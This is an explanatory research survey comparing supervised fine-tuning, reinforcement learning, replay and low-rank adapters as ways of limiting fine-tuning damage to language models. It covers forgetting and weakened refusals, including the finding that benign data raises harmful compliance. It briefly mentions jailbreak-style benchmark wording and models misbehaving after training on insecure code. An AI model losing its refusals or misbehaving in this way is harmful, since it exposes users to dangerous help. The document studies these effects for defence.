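# Low-Rank Adapters, Replay and Safety Data Compared with Reinforcement Learning for Limiting Fine-Tuning Damage

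## What fine-tuning can damage and how the damage is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, usually on a small set of examples for one purpose, such as answering chemistry questions or operating a company's software. It tends to make the model better at that purpose, but it can also make the model worse at things the examples didn't cover and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers, often does less of this damage than the more common method of training on answers that someone else supplies. Several other techniques also aim to limit the damage: training only a small add-on to the model, mixing in older data, mixing in examples of refusal, and keeping the changes away from the parts of the model that matter most for safety. Whether any of them can match reinforcement learning depends a good deal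 on how one measures the damage.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't specifically train it to answer questions. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it behaves like an assistant. Most developers also train it to decline harmful requests, and they call the result an aligned model. Fine-tuning for a particular task usually starts from an aligned model.

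In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies the answers. For a prompt $x$ and a given answer $y^*$ with tokens $y^*_1, y^*_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the given answer, after the prompt and the tokens before it. As those probabilities rise, the loss falls, and the model comes to reproduce the given answers. Two settings turn out to matter a great deal: the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each adjustment.

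In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be as simple as a program that checks whether the final number is right. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average for the model's answers to the same prompt. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer's adjusted score is +0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25, before rescaling. Researchers call the answers used in RL on-policy data because they come from the current model ("policy" means a model's probabilities over answers). SFT answers usually come from a person or a stronger model. Even answers that the same model wrote before training are no longer on-policy once its weights have changed.

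### Three kinds of damage

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability. Researchers call a drop in performance outside the fine-tuning task "forgetting", or "catastrophic forgetting" when it is severe. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they started from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses after instruction tuning on questions about culture and factual knowledge. The paper also cautions that a model with a lower score may still have the knowledge, but in a form that is harder to draw out. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States may add code to its reply, which makes it difficult for the scoring program to extract the answer.

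A model can also lose its refusals, so that it complies with more harmful requests. And it can acquire unwanted behaviour in areas far from the training task. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can lead to misbehaviour on unrelated questions. The term safety degradation covers both problems, and a mathematics test will not detect either of them.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose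 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less harm, raising the share from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness, but they did not test between these explanations.

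The basic finding has held up. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two newer models on the same two datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the starting model had written, harmful compliance rose far less, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or format of the original answers was the main cause. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take audio input.

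How much fine-tuning weakens refusal seems to depend on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Its threshold for weakened refusal was a 10-point rise in harmful compliance. General instruction data usually weakened refusal by this measure. One such dataset, Alpaca, did so in all 21 runs that trained a small add-on to the model, across seven models. School mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions mostly did not, though GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

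Other groups got worse results from the same mathematics data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker safety in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on GSM8K, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety degradation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama-3.1 result directly conflicts with that of Cao and colleagues, who trained the same model on GSM8K and found that its harmful compliance stayed below 2%. The most likely explanation is a difference in the training recipe or the safety test. Narrow task data look less risky than general instructions, but developers cannot count on them being safe.

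Training settings matter too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, without making the models less useful. They conclude that the loss of safety often comes from poor optimisation rather than an inherent conflict between safety and usefulness. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that safety and capability can only be preserved together up to a fundamental limit. Both papers can be right if poor settings cause most of the damage in practice and the theoretical limit matters only once those settings are fixed.

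### Why learning less looks like forgetting less

Most comparisons of fine-tuning methods rest on two quantities. In the version that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use, $A(\pi, T)$ is the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $T$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_1$ the fine-tuned one. Target gain is the improvement on the new task:

$$\text{gain} = A(\pi_1, T_{\text{new}}) - A(\pi_0, T_{\text{new}}).$$

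Non-target drop is the average loss over $M$ other tasks:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[A(\pi_0, T_j) - A(\pi_1, T_j)\bigr].$$

When the average includes safety tests, it can hide a large drop in safety. If refusal falls by 18 points and the other eight categories hold steady, the average across all nine falls by only 2 points.

A bigger trap is that the two quantities move together. Take some invented scores, in per cent:

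| Run | New task | Other tasks | Gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 70 | | |
| Method A, full run | 60 | 62 | 20 | 8 |
| Method B, full run | 46 | 68 | 6 | 2 |
| Method A, stopped early | 46 | 69 | 6 | 1 |

Method A forgets half as much as method B when the trainer stops A at the point where it has learned as little as B. Over the full runs, B appears to forget only a quarter as much as A, but it also learns much less. Dividing forgetting by learning does not correct for this. The ratio is 0.33 for B and 0.40 for the full run of A, so B still looks better, because forgetting need not grow in proportion to learning. In the extreme case, a learning rate of zero causes no forgetting, as Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

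A fair comparison of fine-tuning methods covers the whole trade-off between learning a new task and retaining older ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models by each method under different settings and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on older tasks. They kept a model only if no other run of the same method scored higher on one without scoring lower on the other. The remaining models form the method's learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the best retention it reaches at each level of performance on the new task. One method beats another wherever its frontier is higher, but two frontiers can cross, so the better method may depend on how much new learning the developer needs.

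Drawing the frontier requires searching broadly over settings, above all the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools under two settings. The gentler run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, about one question in a test of 97, but kept 9.27 points more on older abilities. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same tendency in four models with a billion weights each. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, those with higher learning rates had lost more general ability. A researcher who tunes each method only for its best score on the new task can therefore mistake a badly chosen learning rate for a weakness of the method. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, criticize earlier comparisons on these grounds because they judged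 each method at a single learning rate.

Joshi and colleagues offer two rules for picking one model from the frontier. One is to maximise gain minus drop, which counts a point of old ability as equal to a point of new. The other is to set the largest acceptable drop and choose the model with the most gain within that limit. The fixed limit seems more sensible for safety, because few developers would accept a one-point drop in refusals for each one-point gain in chemistry.

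### KL divergence

Accuracy registers only whether answers are right. Researchers also measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model's probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

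Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model $\pi_0$ gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and after fine-tuning the model $\pi_1$ gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms:

- $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi_1) = 0.9\,\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\,\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$
- $\text{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_0) = 0.5\,\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\,\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$

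Suppose instead that fine-tuning almost eliminates the second answer, leaving probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The first direction again gives about 0.37, but the second gives only 0.10, because each direction weights the answers by the distribution that comes first. $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi_1)$ is therefore large when the fine-tuned model has mostly stopped giving answers that the starting model gave, while $\text{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_0)$ is large when it often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave.

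Researchers use both directions. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi_1)$, computed on prompts from the new task. Many RL set-ups include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point and normally uses the other direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_0)$. Researchers also compare the model in training, $\pi$, with an ideal target, $\pi^*$. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues follow the usual convention and call $\text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ forward and $\text{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$ reverse.

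### The usual tests and their blind spots

Most studies draw on the same few public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Content | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and school science | Whether the model can use the knowledge in an open answer |
| HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Choosing a plausible continuation; working out what a pronoun refers to | Damage to the model's own writing |
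| TruthfulQA | Questions that test factual accuracy | Errors in long answers or specialist subjects |
| GSM8K, MATH | Mathematics problems with a checkable result | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right result |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python tasks with automatic tests | Work on larger programs |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | Whether the content is any good |
| AdvBench, HarmBench | Harmful requests | Needless refusal of harmless requests |
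| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests in 44 categories | How harmful a compliant answer is |
| WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest | Harmful requests, some in wording meant to get round refusals | Bad behaviour in ordinary conversation |
| XSTest, OR-Bench | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (XSTest adds unsafe counterparts) | Most of the range of harmful requests |

Average accuracy can hide how many individual answers changed. A model might get 80 of 100 four-option questions right before fine-tuning and 75 after. The net loss is 5, but the model may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 10. Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses and gains question by question, and subtract the number expected from lucky guessing. The correction is small here, leaving forgetting at about 13% of the questions, compared with a 5-point drop in average accuracy.

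Safety scores are noisy. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues saw, the same model with the same data and settings complied with 73% of harmful requests with one random seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues found gaps of up to 26 points between seeds. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence when each was run only once. Compliance is also a crude category. Fraser and colleagues describe one model whose answer to a request for hate speech counted as compliance although the text was essentially harmless.

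A model may refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers anyway. Refusal rates also can't show which is happening, so Cao and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They fitted it on each aligned model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The probe was less accurate on requests from sources it had not been fitted to, even before fine-tuning. A working probe also shows only that the information is present, not that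 the model uses it.

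## The case for reinforcement learning

In 2025 three research groups independently reported that a model forgets much less when it learns a new task through RL than through SFT. They disagree on why, which matters to anyone considering a cheaper method. If RL works because of something a developer can add to SFT, such as fresher training answers or gentler updates, then RL itself may not be necessary.

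### New skills at little cost to old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they collected correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. None of the RL runs included a KL penalty.

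As accuracy on the new task rose, RL left scores on older tasks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on older tasks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept their older abilities at modest levels of new learning but lost them quickly as they approached their best accuracy on the new task. Increasing model size didn't help much. In chemistry, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT.

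In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows gains and drops in percentage points for the two larger models they trained. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with others to the same prompt. A negative drop means that performance on older tasks improved slightly.

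| Model and new task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
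| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO sets a high standard for the other methods. In five of the six cases, it lost at most 0.2 points on older tasks while gaining between 8 and 60 points on the new one. That drop includes two safety tests but doesn't show the change in safety alone. SFT and RL differed even more in a separate test of ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama model's replies won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's. After SFT on Countdown they won none, and after RL they won 42.0%. The SFT model had probably stopped replying in a usable form, rather than lost everything it knew.

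The SFT column is less certain than the GRPO column. Joshi and colleagues repeated the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and reproduced the heavy forgetting using settings as close to the original as they could establish. When they changed the learning rate and batch size, SFT gained as much as GRPO with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when running SFT on the starting model's own answers. It reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy, even after ten epochs (passes through the data). But they compared only two learning rates, too few to settle the matter. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which studied distillation (training a model on a teacher model's probabilities), also found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than on-policy data did.

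The results of Shenfeld and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They tried five learning rates for each method, over ranges that largely overlapped, and compared whole frontiers. But none of their SFT runs on language models used a learning rate below 0.00001, and a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a tiny image classifier, because they needed to train a model hundreds of times and this would take too much computing power with language models. They first trained the classifier to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so many different models could get a perfect score. Language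 tasks often have this property too.

Forgetting closely followed $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi_1)$, the divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the digits. A single curve fitted both RL and SFT and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² of 0.96). Two sets of arbitrary SFT labels produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both lay on this curve. Changes in the weights (R² of 0.34 to 0.58) and in the model's internal activity (0.52 to 0.55) predicted forgetting much less well. In the language models, the fit to KL divergence was looser (R² of 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

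If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little of it when the training answers are close to those the model would already give. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each picture, the label probabilities closest to the starting model's that still gave only correct labels. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from a model already trained with RL did about as well as RL itself. This is the best evidence in the paper that RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on rather than the algorithm. However, the calculation requires the starting model's probability for every correct answer, which is easy to get with ten digits but infeasible with free text.

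### Why the model's own answers keep it close

Besides training on the model's own answers, RL can push down the probability of wrong ones. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Uses correct answers only | Also uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
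| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model writes answers and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO trains on pairs of right and wrong answers from outside sources. The difference in fine-tuning damage came from the source of the answers, and training on wrong answers hardly mattered.

A short proof in the paper suggests why. Suppose a model answers a question with A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and that A and B are both correct. Sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones leaves A and B in their original ratio of five to one, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. Both have grown by a factor of 1/0.6, so the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Models that always answered A or always answered B would also get full marks, but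 their divergences would be larger, at $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$ and $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ nats respectively.

The lemma states that no model that is always correct can do better than the 0.51. If $p$ is the original distribution and $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the version without the wrong answers, then for any always-correct distribution $q$,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{correct}}) - \ln p(\text{correct}).$$

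The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p_{\text{correct}}$. RL with a right-or-wrong reward moves the model towards this filtered version of its own answers. SFT on answers from a teacher who prefers B would move the model much further with no gain in accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL converges to the nearest always-correct model, but only under mathematical conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

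The lemma and the curve for forgetting use opposite directions of KL divergence. The lemma minimises $\text{KL}(q \| p)$, with the new distribution first, while the curve uses $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi_1)$, with the old one first. In the example, the second direction is infinite for any model that never answers C or D, because the starting model sometimes does. If the new model is right 99% of the time instead of always, however, both directions favour keeping the correct answers in their old proportions. With the old distribution first, the divergence is then about 1.2 nats if A and B stay at five to one, and about 4.4 nats if the model almost always answers B (and A only once in a thousand times). In the image experiment, the lemma's direction predicted forgetting almost as well as the other, with an R² of 0.93.

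The argument does not explain why a harmless preference for B should damage anything else. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible answer. A teacher may always write "four" where "4" would be just as correct. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, SFT teaches the model the teacher's style along with the answer, and the weights that encode style also affect which answer the model picks on older prompts. RL rewards both forms equally. If the model starts with no preference between them, RL does not create one, and performance on the old task is preserved. The proof covers a simple linear classifier under specific conditions, so it shows that correct training data can cause forgetting in principle, but not how much of the forgetting in language models comes from style.

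Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route. Lowering the SFT loss amounts to lowering the forward divergence $\text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ from an ideal target $\pi^*$, while RL with a KL penalty lowers the reverse divergence $\text{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. In the RL case, the ideal target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a correct answer's probability grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, relative to a wrong one's. Wrong answers all but vanish and correct ones keep their old proportions, so this target is practically the same as the filtered distribution in the lemma.

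In simulations with bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that reverse KL can preserve old knowledge better than forward KL. Researchers usually expect reverse KL to forget more, because it lets a model concentrate on one kind of answer and abandon others. The simulated model had two humps, one for old knowledge, already nearly in the right place, and a smaller one that had to move to the new task. When the smaller hump had covered most of its target, forward KL had reduced the overlap with old knowledge by 0.12, while reverse KL had left it largely intact. With only one hump, reverse KL did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.70 against 0.64. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-hump case. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for two humps, in which reverse KL puts almost no pressure on an old hump that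 is already right and far from the new one.

Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the small hump started further from its target, which suggests that RL is safest when the model can already partly do the new task. The simulation draws samples from both humps, with three quarters coming from the old one at the start, whereas in real RL all the prompts come from the new task. The old hump is therefore an imperfect stand-in for abilities that those prompts never use.

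### How fresh the answers must be

Writing new answers at every step makes RL slow, so Chen and colleagues asked whether SFT could get the same benefit from slightly outdated answers. In their Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch, and the researchers discard the wrong ones and train on the rest with ordinary SFT. They tested it on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, using IFEval and MMLU. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run also worked fairly well, though the model gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than with GRPO.

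Training only on the starting model's own answers, which Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT, was not enough to prevent forgetting. When they trained the smallest Llama model on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on older tasks with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. This is surprising if closeness to the starting model is all that matters, because the Self-SFT answers came from that model. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers makes the model far more certain of them. Another possible reason is the learning rate of 0.0001, which was 20 times the rate for the larger models and just above the highest that Shenfeld and colleagues tried in SFT on language models.

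Iterative-SFT offers much of RL's retention without an RL algorithm. It still needs a grader to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model that can already produce some right answers. On-policy distillation, which also trains on a model's own answers, uses a teacher instead of a grader.

### Where KL divergence fails to predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in their own experiments. GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, and the correlation across all runs was 0.52. But the relationship sometimes reversed between the two kinds of SFT. On MMLU, the small Qwen model's divergence was three times as large with the larger model's answers as with its own (9.2 against 3.0), yet it forgot less (11.9 points against 14.0). KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well but doesn't reliably rank SFT runs by how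 much they forget.

Other groups have had mixed results too. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but with only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and compared three models that had moved almost equally far. An SFT model kept 83% of its older ability and a distilled model kept 95%, while the RL model lost almost nothing. But the RL run was small and raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.4 points, so there was little opportunity for damage.

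In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the components that move information between tokens. By swapping the activity of individual heads between prompts, they identified 297 heads, about half of the total, that mattered for answering chemistry questions. After two epochs, the SFT model still used 59.0% of these heads and the RL model 72.5%. The RL model also kept more of its older abilities, even though its answers had moved further from the starting model's in KL divergence.

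Rojas Nunez and colleagues calculated the divergence on the older tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues on the new one, so the apparent contradiction between the two studies may not be real. The RL run by Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started from the SFT model, not the original, so it was a second stage of training rather than an alternative to SFT. Their study covered one model and one task, and it shows that preserved heads and preserved abilities can occur together, but not that the first causes the second.

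### Selective updates

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT reduced accuracy from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still cut the score to 33.2%, so training on the tasks in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

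The researchers ruled out the KL penalty and step-by-step reasoning as explanations. Removing the KL penalty hardly changed GRPO's average accuracy over the seven tasks (59.5% without it, 60.0% with it), although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning also made little difference. They point instead to how GRPO scores answers. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the average and the reward produces no update. GRPO therefore doesn't change the model on questions it has mastered or questions far beyond its ability, whereas SFT always pushes it towards the given answer.

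This comparison has weaknesses. RL used a learning rate one tenth as high as SFT's, and the paper reports no search over learning rates for either method. RL also learned some tasks less well. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, the RL algorithm GRPO finished at 41.3% and SFT at 62.2%. Another RL algorithm, ReMax, did not protect the model, whose MMLU-Pro score fell 12.1 points when it reasoned step by step.

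Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation because REINFORCE also forgets little in most of their tests, although it doesn't compare answers with an average. Their objection is only partly convincing, because REINFORCE trains on questions the model has mastered but still makes no update when every answer is wrong and scores 0. Self-SFT is a better test of whether skipping questions the model always gets wrong limits forgetting. It also leaves out questions that the starting model never answers correctly, yet it forgot heavily. The two results suggest that selective updates are not enough to explain RL's advantage, though they may contribute to it.

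### What RL itself forgets

RL's good record may partly reflect easy tests. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, note that the seven datasets in the study by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They built a new sequence from five recent datasets, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and chose tasks on which the starting model did poorly. Models trained on this sequence with standard RL also forgot earlier tasks badly. This fits the simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which RL started to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model could already do.

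Luo and colleagues also argue that the usual KL penalty looks in the wrong place, because it measures change on prompts from the new task. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $\bar{D}$ the average KL divergence per token on prompts from the old task. With right-or-wrong rewards and answers of up to 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0002 nats guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points. Divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the new and old tasks are similar. In their experiments, GRPO's penalty slowed new learning without reducing forgetting.

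Research on robots provides some evidence that RL limits forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used RL to train robot-control models on a series of tasks and found little forgetting. Replacing RL with SFT led to heavy forgetting, but RL was only one of several components the method needed.

RL can also make a model worse at parts of the task it is being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked individual test questions in logic, mathematics and coding during GRPO runs without a KL penalty. For each question, they compared the model's current success rate with its best so far. Counting the best result on each question, Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, gained 28.2 points in mathematics, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end. The average score shows only the net gain of 10.7. Forgetting usually means damage outside the task, so these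 losses don't contradict the small drops that Chen and colleagues report. But some of the lost abilities were ones the model had before training. In mathematics and coding, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell below the starting model's.

The selective updates that Lai and colleagues regard as protective may also contribute to forgetting. Once a model gets every answer to a question right, GRPO stops training on it, and updates from other questions can slowly undo the skill. If the model then gets every answer wrong, GRPO again gets no training signal from the question, and the skill may never return. To isolate the effect of this shifting mix of training questions, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused larger losses in all six settings. For a Llama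 model learning to code, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Similar losses persisted when the data also included questions that the model had answered perfectly, so the lack of training on mastered questions can't fully explain them.

One remedy for skill loss during RL is to store successful answers and mix some of them back into training as a small SFT term. This reduced the losses in seven of eight settings. Qwen3-8B-Base lost 4.5 points in mathematics instead of 17.5, and its final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 34.4%. The largest improvement came on cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary RL stalled at 31.8% because the model no longer produced correct answers to the questions it was failing, while RL with stored answers reached 58.6%. A KL penalty was less effective. At high learning rates, stored answers reliably stopped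 training from collapsing, but the penalty didn't. The penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, so it can't protect skills the model has acquired since then.

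## The case for low-rank adapters

RL seems to limit damage mainly through the answers a model trains on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead restricts how the weights can change, so a developer can combine it with ordinary SFT and needs no grader. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, not to prevent forgetting. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000. Researchers later found that models trained this way often kept more of their older abilities, though in some comparisons they had also learned less.

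### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix $W_0$ turns the input $x$ into the output $W_0x$. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of $W_0$. With LoRA, the trainer freezes $W_0$ and learns a correction $\Delta$, written as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\alpha}{r}AB.$$

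If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$. The trainer chooses the rank $r$, usually between 8 and 64, and the constant $\alpha$.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count. At rank 256, the share is 12.5%.

These few numbers can still change the whole matrix, because each entry of $AB$ combines a row of $A$ with a column of $B$. With rank 1 and a small matrix:

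$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.3 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.3 & 0.2\\0.2 & 0.6 & 0.4\\-0.1 & -0.3 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here six numbers change nine weights, but every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row. Full fine-tuning could set all nine weights independently. After training, the developer can permanently add $\Delta$ to $W_0$. All 16.8 million entries of the merged matrix may then differ from the originals, and the model runs as fast as the original.

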